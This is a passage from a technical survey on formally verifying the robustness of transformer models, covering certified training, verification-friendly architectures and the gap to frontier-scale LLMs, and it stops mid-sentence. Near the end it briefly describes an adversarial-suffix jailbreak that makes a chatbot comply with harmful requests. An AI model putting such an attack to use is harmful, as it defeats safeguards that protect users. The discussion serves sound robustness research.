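Exhaustive checking shows that adversarial training is far worse than certified training against typing errors, although it looks slightly better when HotFlip is the only test. The advantage of certified training is much smaller for up to three synonym replacements, at 76.5% against 74.6%. Synonym replacements produce at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, compared with up to 1.4 million for typing errors, so an attack used in training misses fewer of the harmful versions.

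### A transformer with one layer

Xu and colleagues brought certified training to transformers in 2020. Their classifier has one layer, four heads and a hidden size of 64, accepts at most 32 tokens, and omits the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation. The attacker replaces words in SST-2 sentences with synonyms from lists. Over the first 10 of 25 training epochs, each replacement's embedding moves from the original word's embedding to its own true position.

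The table shows results for their transformer and for a bidirectional LSTM of the same hidden size. For ordinary training, it lists the best of three verifiers. The other rows average five runs that allowed up to six replacements during training:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 replacement | Certified, up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
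| Transformer, intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, linear then intervals | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| LSTM, ordinary | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, intervals | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM, linear then intervals | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Certified training doubles the transformer's certified accuracy at six replacements and lowers its clean accuracy by 3.5 points. The verifier proves robustness for almost 99% of the sentences that the final model classifies correctly.

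Certified accuracy does not fall as the attacker gets more replacements. For the rows with interval training alone, this follows from the method, because the interval bounds ignore the limit on replacements and always allow every word to change. The mixed method also ends with 15 epochs of pure interval training, which prepares the network for changes to every word. The synonym lists may also help, because a classifier can become robust by relying on words that the attacker cannot change. Xu and colleagues build their lists with the procedure of Jia and colleagues, who report that about half of a 50,000-word vocabulary has no allowed replacement.

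On the transformer, the mixed method beats intervals by 0.8 points, which is more than the variation between runs would explain, but the advantage may come from the verifier rather than from training. Xu and colleagues verify the mixed models with linear bounds but, judging by the flat results for the interval models, appear to have verified those with intervals. Checking both with the same verifier would separate the effect of training from that of the verifier. On the LSTM, the advantage is well within the variation between runs.

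Xu and colleagues also trained a transformer using linear bounds throughout, with one replacement allowed. Its certified accuracy was 77.0%, slightly below the 77.3% of the mixed schedule, and its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher. This agrees with the finding that tighter bounds do not improve training, although the differences are small.

The paper's other contribution to training is loss fusion. A linear verifier normally has to bound the margin over each rival class, so the work grows with the number of classes. Loss fusion treats the loss itself as the network's output and bounds the single sum

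$$S = \sum_j e^{-m_j}$$

from above. (The main text calls this a lower bound, but the proof uses an upper one, as it must.) For a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an epoch with the largest batches that fit in memory took 259 times as long as ordinary training without loss fusion and 5.6 times as long with it. Xu and colleagues report these savings only for image models. A sentiment classifier with two classes has only one rival and therefore one margin to bound, so loss fusion has little to save there.

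### Deeper transformers and images

The one-layer result does not extend easily to large pretrained models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds give no usable result for BERT, because they grow exponentially with depth. Ataei calls interval bounds vacuous even for single attention heads of GPT-2. Neither finding rules out training a deep transformer with interval bounds from the beginning, since these bounds are also useless on small networks before certified training. But the warm-up would have to start from a much smaller perturbation, and each added layer would make it harder to get right.

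We found no studies that train vision transformers mainly with interval or linear bounds, so we have no clean and certified accuracies to compare with the language results. The closest example is the three-layer CIFAR-10 model from the verification competition. It was trained with a small interval penalty, but its certified accuracy on unfiltered images is unknown.

Searches also find no certified training of other transformers in 2025 or 2026. Research on interval training continues, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), but the recent papers give interval rules only for affine layers and increasing activations. A transformer also needs rules for products and softmax. Jia and colleagues had already derived such rules in 2019, so instability and lost accuracy are more likely obstacles than missing formulas.

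### What the network gives up

Certified training lowered clean accuracy in all of these language experiments. The loss ranged from 1.9 points for character changes in news articles to 8 points (from 89% to 81%) for the convolutional network on IMDB. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, an epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. Verification afterwards is fast, however. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

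The certified IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is below the ordinary network's test accuracy, so the lost accuracy is not due to overfitting. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

Training with interval bounds may restrict the weights too much. To keep intervals from growing in an affine map, the absolute weights into each neuron must sum to at most 1. With 64 inputs, equal weights can be no larger than 1/64, whereas their usual size is about 1/8. If the inputs vary independently, the neuron's output varies only an eighth as much as they do. A network trained under this constraint loses useful signal along with harmful sensitivity, and it cannot easily compute differences between similar features.

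Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable with any training method, because synonym lists can contain replacements that change a review's meaning. Chains of listed replacements can even connect opposites. Jia and colleagues found that giving all connected words the same embedding would merge 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Certified training avoids this because it only requires the model to give the same answer when words are replaced from their own lists, not from lists further along a chain.

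A certificate applies only to the perturbations that the verifier checks. Xu and colleagues trained a transformer using linear bounds and allowing one synonym replacement. Its certified accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.9% when the attacker could make six replacements. Training against synonyms gives no guarantee about deleted words or typing errors. To cover those changes, a developer needs bounds for them and probably another round of training. Training also changes the weights, so the certificates apply to the new network and not the one it replaces.

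### Attention regularisation in 2026

A cheaper approach is to penalise the sensitivity of attention without computing a worst-case margin. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, add such a penalty to the loss of a standard transformer. If $o_{if}$ is entry $f$ of the attention output at position $i$, and $x_{jg}$ is entry $g$ of the input at position $j$, they use interval arithmetic to find limits

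$$A_{ifjg} \ge \left|\frac{\partial o_{if}}{\partial x_{jg}}\right|, \qquad L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda \sum_{i,f,j,g} A_{ifjg}.$$

If the limits hold throughout the perturbation set, they bound how far each output of one attention layer can move, but they aren't enough to prove anything about the classifier's prediction.

The main results measure robustness under attack. For BERT on IMDB, accuracy under the word-replacement attack TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 85.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92% and training took almost no extra time per epoch. The image experiments use a PGD attack with only two steps, which is far weaker than the attack used to filter images for the verification competition. The 2019 results for typing errors show that a network can resist the attack used in a test and still fail on most sentences.

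An appendix does claim certificates. It states that the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$\epsilon \le \frac{m(X)}{\|\nabla h_c(X)^\top A\|_q},$$

where $m$ is the margin and $h_c$ is the score of the predicted class as a function of the attention output. The proof has several gaps. It limits the change in the predicted class's score but not in the rivals' scores. If the margin is 1, the predicted score falls by 0.6 and a rival's score rises by 0.6, the prediction changes although neither score has moved by as much as the margin. The formula also uses the gradient at the original input, while the proof needs it at an unknown point between the original and the perturbed input, where later nonlinear layers can make it larger.

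The proof also wrongly replaces a sum of absolute values with one in which positive and negative terms can cancel. If $h_c$ has derivatives 1 and $-1$ with respect to two attention outputs, and both limits in $A$ are 1, the terms cancel to zero and the formula gives an unlimited radius. But the two outputs can move in opposite directions, which changes the score by up to twice the size of the perturbation.

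The reported radii are further from a proof, because Bouri and colleagues approximate the sensitivity term when they compute them. They report "certified accuracy" of 99.4% on IMDB at a radius of 0.1, although the model's clean accuracy in the main results is 91.9%. Their definition counts every prediction that stays the same, whether or not it is correct, so the figure can exceed clean accuracy and is not certified accuracy in the usual sense. An accompanying picture marks synonyms of "fantastic" as safe if they fall inside a circle on a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings. Projection can only shorten distances, so a word inside the circle may lie outside the ball in the full space.

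ART may well make transformers more robust, but the published evidence for this comes from testing them against attacks. A certificate would need a lower bound on the margin that holds through all twelve of BERT's layers, and ART's penalty on attention does not provide one.

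## Changing the architecture to make verification easier

Certified training changes a network's weights but keeps its operations. Developers can also replace the operations that are hardest to bound, which in a transformer are softmax, the products in attention, and the division in layer normalisation. Each replacement gives a different model, which may be less accurate than the original.

### Normalisation without the division

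Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is linear, and then divides by the standard deviation, which is not. Suppose a vector has four entries whose deviations from their mean are 1, −1, 1 and −1, each uncertain by up to $r$. The standard deviation is at least $1 - r$, so a verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gets an upper limit of

$$\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

on the normalised entries. The limit is 1.2 for $r = 0.1$, 3 for $r = 0.5$ and 19 for $r = 0.9$, although no normalised vector of four entries can have an entry above $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

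Without the division, normalisation is linear and a verifier can propagate it exactly. Shi and colleagues compared this version, which they used in their main models, with standard normalisation and with no normalisation at all. The averages for one word moving within a Euclidean ball were:

| Dataset and layers | Normalisation | Accuracy | Attack bound | Certified radius | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
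| Yelp, 1 | Standard | 91.7 | 15.4 | 0.019 | 0.13% |
| | No division | 91.5 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% |
| | None | 91.4 | 0.905 | 0.447 | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 | Standard | 92.0 | 15.5 | 0.002 | 0.016% |
| | No division | 91.5 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% |
| | None | 91.5 | 1.042 | 0.154 | 15% |
| SST, 1 | Standard | 83.0 | 15.6 | 0.013 | 0.082% |
| | No division | 83.2 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 69% |
| | None | 83.0 | 0.628 | 0.447 | 71% |
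| SST, 2 | Standard | 82.5 | 15.6 | 0.003 | 0.017% |
| | No division | 83.5 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 50% |
| | None | 83.5 | 0.610 | 0.306 | 50% |

On the one-layer Yelp model, the certified radius rises by a factor of 25, but the attack bound falls by a factor of 15. Distances in the two models are probably on different scales, so the lower attack bound may not mean a loss of robustness. The original design normalises straight after the embedding layer, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a 256-entry vector a length of about 16 if the learned gains are near 1. The attack bounds of all four standard models are close to that value. The certified share, which does not depend on scale, rises by a factor of 370 to 2,900.

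Only the normalisation changes in this comparison. Accuracy changes by −0.5 to +1.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Subtracting the mean makes little difference to accuracy or the certified share, so nearly all the benefit comes from removing the division. However, the models have only one or two layers, and normalisation matters most for training deep networks.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed normalisation from a much larger model, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Starting from a trained model, he replaced its 25 normalisations one at a time with division by a fixed number, while training for another 5,000 steps. This division is linear, so he could then merge it into the next weight matrix. The average prediction loss on web text rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This may understate how much removing normalisation hurts prediction, because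 the model without normalisation had trained for 5,000 more steps than the model he compared it with.

Training with a replacement from the beginning worked less well. Somani's best candidate, BandNorm, centres the vector and then limits the total size of its positive and its negative entries. It is piecewise linear, but it raised the loss of an otherwise ordinary model by 0.184. The verifier also proved robustness only where the perturbation stayed within one linear piece. In one small model, half of the 128 inputs for each task lay so close to a boundary between pieces that the proof failed, although no perturbation seemed to change the answer. Splitting the perturbation set at the boundary might have completed these proofs, but removing the normalisation made that unnecessary.

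### Sparsemax instead of softmax

Sparsemax turns a row of scores into the closest point, in Euclidean distance, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. If $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the scores in order, the weights are

$$a_i = \max(0,\, s_i - \tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)} - 1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the largest number for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)} > s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)}$. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −1, this gives $k = 2$, $\tau = 0.3$ and weights of 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. Softmax would give 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07.

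As long as the same scores keep positive weights, every weight is a linear function of the scores. Sparsemax therefore consists of a finite number of linear pieces. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used this to write an entire transformer as an optimisation problem that a general solver can handle:

1. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 describe the order of the scores.
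2. More such variables mark the scores with positive weights, which determines $k$.
3. A constraint containing a product of variables defines $\tau$.
4. Further constraints of this kind describe the products of queries and keys, and of weights and values.
5. The solver looks for the nearest input that changes the prediction.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax makes it possible to write verification as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Softmax does not fit this form because it contains exponentials. Attention with sparsemax still contains products, but the solver can split their ranges until it finds the true minimum. Given enough time, it computes the true robust radius instead of a lower bound.

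The encoding has a small gap. Step 2 requires the quantity $1 + k\,s_{(k)} - (s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(k)})$ to be either at most 0 or at least $10^{-6}$, which excludes inputs that give a value in between. Changing $10^{-6}$ to 0 would close the gap safely, because both choices give the same weights at exactly 0. The solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so "exact" here means exact up to numerical tolerances.

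Liao and colleagues applied the method to lane-departure warning. A network takes one second of highway driving data, recorded in ten steps, and predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane on the left, on the right or not at all. The transformer they verified has one layer with two heads of width 4, and its normalisation omits the division. They allowed only the last of the ten steps to change. On five test inputs, the solver averaged 2,367 seconds with the plain encoding and 223 seconds when the researchers supplied interval bounds, including new ones for sparsemax, and searched outwards from the original input in stages.

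Replacing softmax did not reduce classification accuracy here. Across one- and two-layer models with three kinds of normalisation, accuracy with and without softmax never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. In language modelling, sparsemax raised the loss of Somani's GPT-2-sized model by 0.063, which increases its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 6.5%. Both comparisons are controlled, although the language-modelling comparison relies on single training runs.

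### Were the transformers more robust?

Liao and colleagues compared their transformer with a feed-forward network of similar size, in which a second feed-forward part replaces attention. The transformer was more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%. Of 60 inputs that both classified correctly, the transformer had the larger robust radius on 26 and the feed-forward network on 32, with two ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

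A second experiment, which gave a clearer result, tested five trained networks of each kind on 20 inputs each, with a total change of at most 0.01. The feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases, and the transformers in 69 of 100. Because the verifier finds true radii, loose bounds cannot explain this difference, although they could in most other comparisons between architectures.

Sparsemax might explain part of it. With two scores, the sparsemax weight changes at a rate of 1/2 as one score rises, while the softmax weight never changes faster than 1/4. A sparsemax transformer could therefore be more sensitive than a softmax one, unless training makes the scores smaller to compensate. The study doesn't measure the robustness of softmax transformers, so its findings apply to small sparsemax models on one driving task. It also doesn't test whether sparsemax has tighter linear bounds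 than softmax, which a verifier such as CROWN-BaF would need.

A more radical change is to replace softmax with a ReLU or a sigmoid applied to each score separately. Each weight would then depend on only one score, with no division by an uncertain sum. But the weights would no longer be constrained to sum to one, and in softmax that constraint stops the looseness from growing in a long row. Dividing by the number of tokens, a known constant, would limit this growth again.

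### Attention based on distance

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than $K$ times that amount. If a classifier's margin is Lipschitz with constant $K$ and equals $m$ at some input, no perturbation smaller than $m/K$ can change the prediction. The same $K$ applies to every input, so certifying each one would not require propagating bounds for it.

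Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $c$ and $-c$, and let every weight matrix equal 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens. If it moves slightly away from zero, its output changes at a rate of

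$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2c^2}{3}.$$

The second term is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 67 for $c = 10$ and about 6,670 for $c = 100$, so no single $K$ bounds the rate for every $c$.

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance:

$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W x_i - W x_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Distant tokens now get exponentially small weights, which more than offsets their size. In the example, the rate of change is at most 1.65 for every value of $c$.

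Queries and keys must share the matrix $W$, or the rate of change again has no limit. For example, if a query is twice its token and a key equals its token, then for the tokens $t$ and $3t$, the first query, $2t$, is equally far from both keys. Its weight is then split evenly between the two tokens, however far apart they are.

With the shared matrix and one extra linear map, Kim and colleagues prove that if every coordinate can move by the same amount, the constant is at most

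$$4\phi^{-1}(n - 1) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \phi(z) = z e^{z+1},$$

multiplied by norms of the weight matrices. The first term grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of tokens, from 7.3 for 32 tokens to 17.7 for 1,000.

Bound propagation can work without a global Lipschitz constant for attention, because perturbation sets are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that ordinary attention is Lipschitz on inputs within a ball, and that real inputs always lie in one. The known constants grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Standard layer normalisation helps because it limits the size of its output, and so of the inputs to attention. Removing the division by the standard deviation makes normalisation easier to bound but also removes this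 limit.

Even distance-based attention would give weak certificates if a verifier multiplied the constants of successive layers. With 32 tokens, heads of width 64 and matrix norms of 1, the constant is 7.4 for attention and 8.4 with the residual connection. The product over six such layers is about 350,000, not counting the feed-forward parts.

The change has mixed effects on bound propagation. A token's score with itself is always zero, and if two tokens move together, their difference stays exact. But if only one word changes, the first layer of an ordinary transformer needs a relaxation only for that word's score with itself. With distances, that score is exact, but the word's scores with all the other words become squares of uncertain numbers, which need relaxations.

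These changes seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Kim and colleagues tested them one at a time in models that predict text character by character. Switching to distances had almost no effect, and sharing the query and key matrix made the models slightly worse. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for the distance-based version. The distance-based version trained stably with up to 18 layers, while ordinary attention failed beyond 10. When each attention block was scaled down so that its constant was at most 1, the best loss was 1.029, which took 16 layers to reach. The experiments measured prediction, stability and whether the layers were invertible, but did not certify robustness, so the benefit for verification remains theoretical.

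### Proofs about circuits

The remaining products are the main obstacle in Somani's work. He aims to prove facts about a circuit, a small part of a model that carries out one task, rather than the whole model. He uses a solver to search for an input that violates a stated property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. His models have no normalisation and use sparsemax and LeakyReLU, a ReLU variant with a small slope for negative inputs.

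One task is to decide whether the next token should be a closing single or double quote. Somani proves four properties of a circuit over a fixed list of prompts:

- It makes the same choice as a short symbolic program.
- Changing irrelevant parts of a prompt does not change its choice.
- Every connection in it affects the choice for at least one prompt.
- Its choice survives small changes to the last internal vector before the output.

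For a model with about 8,000 parameters, he proved all four for this task and a similar one with brackets, each with 128 possible inputs. At GPT-2's size, direct encodings of the extracted circuits remained intractable because attention at width 768 creates too many products of unknowns. Finding a small exact circuit was also difficult. A quote circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512 but needed 340 connections and all 144 attention heads.

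Somani therefore changed the model further. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that use each token's identity and position to determine where to attend. This removes the products of queries and keys. He adjusted how the new heads read and write their vectors and froze all other parameters. The final quote circuit has three connections and uses only one of the two heads. He verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

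The proof is fast because little remains to search. Once the prompt is fixed, so are the attention weights and the sign of every LeakyReLU input, and the verifier only has to evaluate the circuit in exact arithmetic. As Somani acknowledges, trying all 1,280 prompts is enough to compare the choices. Only the fourth property covers infinitely many cases, and it involves a single linear map. If $m$ is the margin and $u$ and $u'$ are the output weights for the two kinds of quote, the certified radius is

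$$\frac{m}{\|u - u'\|_1}.$$

This is only the last step of bound propagation. The smallest radius was 0.015, but it bounds noise added just before the output and does not cover changes to the prompt.

### A proof about a different model

Strictly speaking, a proof about a redesigned model does not establish anything about the original, because two models can agree on every test and still differ elsewhere in the perturbation set. In another of Somani's experiments, a symbolic program matched every example used to select it, but the solver then found an input on which the program's output differed from that of the network it was meant to describe.

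As with rounding errors, a proof about the redesigned model could also apply to the original if someone bounded the difference between the two models' margins. But proving that bound normally requires bounding the original's softmax and normalisation, the operations the redesign was supposed to avoid.

The objection matters much less if the developer deploys the redesigned model. For the small classifiers of Shi and colleagues and Liao and colleagues, this would reduce accuracy little or not at all. Somani's final model has a perplexity of 25.6 on web text, compared with about 23.0 for his ordinary GPT-2 baseline, and he did not test it on other tasks.

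Deploying it would still leave most of the model unverified. When Somani disabled both program heads, the full model still chose the right quote for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network already performed the same task. The proof covers the three-connection circuit on its own, so it does not guarantee the full model's output, even on those prompts.

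## The distance to frontier-scale language models

Unlike Somani's circuit proofs, bound propagation covers a whole network, but so far only networks that are tiny by current standards.

### Counting the weights

To compare sizes, count the entries of the weight matrices in each layer and leave out the embeddings. Attention has four matrices of size $d \times d$, where $d$ is the width, and the feed-forward part has two of size $d \times f$, where $f$ is its hidden width. A model with $N$ layers therefore has

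$$N\,(4d^2 + 2df)$$

weights. The three-layer models of Shi and colleagues have $d = 256$ and $f = 512$, which gives 1.6 million. The six-layer models that Liu and colleagues used to test BuFFeT have $d = f = 512$, which gives 9.4 million. TinyBERT, which they chose as a more practical example, is smaller than that.

Mistral Large 4, a current language model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). It uses only 52 billion of them for any one token because it is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks and a router picks a few for each token.

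| Model | Layers | Width | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, largest | 3 | 256 | 1.6 million |
| TinyBERT | 4 | 312 | 4.6 million |
| Liu and colleagues, largest | 6 | 512 | 9.4 million |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | 768 | 85 million |
| Mistral Large 4, active | – | – | 52 billion |
| Mistral Large 4, total | – | – | 1.05 trillion |

Mistral Large 4 is about 111,000 times as large as the biggest BuFFeT model, or 5,500 times counting only its active parameters. The Mistral figures include embeddings, which make little difference at that size. Between 2020 and 2026, the models in these two verification papers grew sixfold. At that rate, verifiers would take almost 40 years to reach the present size of Mistral Large 4. This extrapolation is crude because researchers choose test models partly for convenience, not always at the limit of what their verifier can handle.

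The gap in input length is also large. Mistral AI lists a context of one million tokens, while Shi and colleagues tested sentences of at most 32 tokens.

The largest transformers that bound propagation has certified from input to prediction appear to have around ten million weights. *GaLileo* tested deeper models with 12 layers, but a 12-layer model of width 256 has only 6.3 million weights if its feed-forward part is twice that width. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out rules for BERT-tiny and GPT-2. BERT-tiny has two layers of width 128 and, excluding embeddings, is only a quarter the size of the three-layer models from 2020. GPT-2 would be nine times the size of BuFFeT's models. However, the certificates in that paper concern findings about a model's inner workings, such as which token a head attends to most. To certify that finding, a verifier only has to compare attention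 scores, so it can skip softmax.

### Memory for linear bounds

A forward verifier stores a lower and an upper linear bound for every neuron, with one coefficient for each coordinate that can change. Suppose $t$ of $n$ tokens can change. One vector per token gives $nd$ neurons, each bound has $td$ coefficients, and each coefficient takes four bytes, so the bounds for one layer need

$$2 \times 4 \times nd \times td = 8\,n\,t\,d^2 \text{ bytes}.$$

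| Tokens | Width | One token can change | All tokens can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 17 MB | 537 MB |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 4.4 TB | 36 PB |
| 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 537 TB | 537 EB |

The memory in the first row fits easily on one graphics processor. With 192 GB per processor, the second row needs 23 processors if one token can change and about 188,000 if they all can. The third row is for a full million-token context. When every token can change, it needs memory measured in exabytes, each a million terabytes, which is not realistic.

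These figures cover only one vector per token. The attention scores add much more, because each head has one score for every pair of tokens. With 8,192 tokens, 64 heads and one token that can change, the linear bounds on one layer's scores would take up 281 TB. A verifier can instead process one row of one head at a time, which takes 537 MB.

In a model that generates text, masking later tokens can save memory, because all values before the first changed token stay exact. If only the last of the 8,192 tokens can change, the bounds for one layer shrink from 4.4 TB to 537 MB.

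### One output is cheap, but the neurons in between are not

A backward computation needs far less memory for a single output. The verifier keeps one coefficient for each neuron in the current layer as it traces a margin back through the network. These coefficients take up 268 MB for 8,192 tokens of width 8,192, regardless of how many tokens can change.

Computing the numerical ranges of the intermediate neurons takes the most computation. If the feed-forward part is four times as wide as the rest of the model, each layer has 268 million neurons that enter its activation function, and a fully backward verifier has to trace each one. At one second per trace, the lower bounds alone would take 8.5 years per layer.

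Using intervals for these ranges would take less computation, but the ranges would be so wide that the backward pass would be unlikely to prove anything.

More hardware can remove much of this obstacle. The traces for different neurons are independent, so many processors can compute them at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two techniques used to train large language models to verification. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across several processors. Fully sharded data parallelism stores only a share of the weights on each processor and collects a layer's weights when the computation reaches that layer. These techniques let a verifier hold larger networks but do not tighten its bounds.

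The running times of CROWN-BaF, BuFFeT's baseline, give a rough idea of the computation a deep, wide model would need. Its average time on SST rose from 1.05 seconds with three layers to 11.4 seconds with six. If every further doubling multiplied the time by ten, 96 layers would take about 32 hours at the same width. Widening the model from 512 to 8,192 would multiply the work for matrix products by about 4,096, bringing the total to 15 years on the two processors that Liu and colleagues used. A thousand such processors could finish in about 11 days. This estimate is for a short sentence with one changed word and assumes perfect parallelism, but it suggests that a determined developer could pay for the computation, although the proof would probably still fail.

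### What more hardware would not fix

Bounds tend to loosen with depth, which shrinks the radius that can be certified. If certified radii kept shrinking as fast as CROWN-BaF's did between 6 and 12 layers on SST, the radius at 80 layers would be about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, which is too small to change a number near 1 in double precision. Branch-and-bound can tighten the bounds with more computation, but each neuron it splits can double the number of cases.

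A classifier gives one answer, whereas a language model generates a reply one token at a time, using the prompt and the tokens so far to pick the next one. If the model always picks the most probable token, a verifier can certify the whole reply in one pass instead of running again for each token. It runs on the prompt together with the original reply and proves, at each position in the reply, that the original next token keeps the highest score under every allowed change to the prompt. The first token then stays the same, so the second step sees the same first token as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

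A single near-tie anywhere in the reply breaks this kind of proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 200 tokens has about 20 million margins, all of which must be positive. Many failures would be harmless, such as a switch from "big" to "large". To allow harmless changes, the verifier would have to follow both continuations after each possible switch. If 20 positions each had two possible tokens, there would be about a million replies to cover.

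Most chatbots also choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies even without a perturbation. The verifier therefore has to bound the probability of an unwanted reply rather than prove that the reply does not change.

Mistral Large 4 routes each token to four of 128 experts, plus one expert that all tokens share, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. When the fourth and fifth highest router scores are nearly equal, a tiny change to the input can swap one expert for the other. The layer's output can then jump, because the two experts may produce different outputs for the same input.

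If the verifier can prove that the router's top four experts stay the same, it can treat the layer as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Otherwise it has to bound every set of experts the router could pick, out of 10.7 million possible sets of four. A single near-tie creates only two cases, but the cases multiply across tokens and layers. In a model with 60 such layers, 8,192 tokens require about 490,000 routing decisions. If one in 10,000 is a near-tie and the ties are independent, there are $2^{49}$ combinations, or about 560 trillion. The verifier could instead enclose the outputs of both experts in one set, which is sound but loosens the bounds at every near-tie.

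**Low precision.** Large models usually run with 16 or fewer bits per number. The verifier can analyse the rounded weights directly, but rounding the intermediate results is harder to handle because they depend on the input. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, so it can move a vector of length 1 by about 0.004. That is about the same as the average radius that CROWN-BaF certified for 12-layer models on SST. A certificate with a radius this small for the real-valued network may therefore not apply to the program that runs.

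Debbas and colleagues bound the rounding error of each uncertain neuron by adding a new noise symbol of half a rounding step. Their method does not yet cover attention. With 8,192 tokens and vectors of width 8,192, it would add 67 million symbols each time the model rounds one vector per token.

Bound propagation needs a property that can be written as a formula over the network's outputs. For a sentiment classifier, a positive margin is enough, but there is no such formula for "The model never helps anyone build a weapon." A verifier could try to prove that the reply starts with a refusal, because that is a statement about margins. But a reply that starts with "I can't help with that" may go on to help, and a reply without these words may be harmless. Another option is to attach a second network that scores replies for harm and verify both networks together, but the proof would then be only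 as reliable as those scores.

The set of inputs is just as hard to define. Ataei cites an attack by Zou and colleagues that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, most of which look like nonsense. A small ball around the embeddings of the original request contains none of these strings, and a box that holds every possible embedding at 20 positions is probably far too wide to give a useful bound.

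### Will the methods scale?

Liu and colleagues make the most direct claim that these methods will scale. They found that the ratio of their optimisation time to CROWN-BaF's running time does not increase with model depth. Because CROWN-BaF is fast, they conclude that their method should also scale to more complex models. They add that better optimisers and hardware could make it faster, and that six-layer models and compact ones such as TinyBERT are already widely deployed.

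The stable ratio is good evidence that optimisation scales as well as CROWN-BaF, but not that CROWN-BaF scales well. CROWN-BaF's time grew by a factor of 190 on SST and 100 on Yelp between one layer and six. If it grew with the square of the depth, as the number of coefficient matrices does, the factor would be 36. The argument is also about speed, and the larger certified radii are more relevant. But even the best gain in radius, a factor of 3.6, cannot offset a decline that compounds every few layers.

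*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a different reason for optimism. Its authors use the structure of layer normalisation to prove that the width of each normalised entry's range is at most

$$2|\gamma_k|\sqrt{d - 1},$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the learned gain. This limit does not depend on the size of the perturbation, the number of layers before it or the number of noise symbols. Errors therefore cannot grow without limit from layer to layer.

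However, the limit is weak because it holds for every input. For GPT-2's width of 768 and a gain of 1, it allows each entry to lie anywhere between −27.7 and 27.7, although a typical entry has a size of about 1. If the computed ranges grow to this limit, they contain no information by themselves about the original prompt. A proof about a small perturbation needs much tighter ranges, so its success depends on how many correlations between neurons the verifier can keep. The paper uses polynomial zonotopes to try to keep these correlations.

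Shi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their method applies in principle to any number of layers, but they left out BERT as too hard. Six years later, BuFFeT's largest models are still much smaller than BERT. Rezazadeh and Davoodi say that complete verifiers work on small instances but do not scale to dense softmax attention. Somani's direct encodings of GPT-2-sized circuits also proved intractable. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's own algorithm solves the softmax step quickly and remains practical for rows of 512 scores, so that step is unlikely to be what limits model size.

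Bound propagation seems unlikely to scale to frontier language models trained in the ordinary way. The best hope for larger models is certified training from the start, which has so far worked for one-layer transformers, with some loss of accuracy. The developer of a leading chatbot would probably have to accept such a loss too, and would still need a property worth proving.

### Statistical certificates

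Statistical methods avoid the problem of depth because they run the model instead of propagating bounds through its layers, but their guarantees are weaker.

One example is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p > 0.5$ a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No change to the input of Euclidean length less than

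$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

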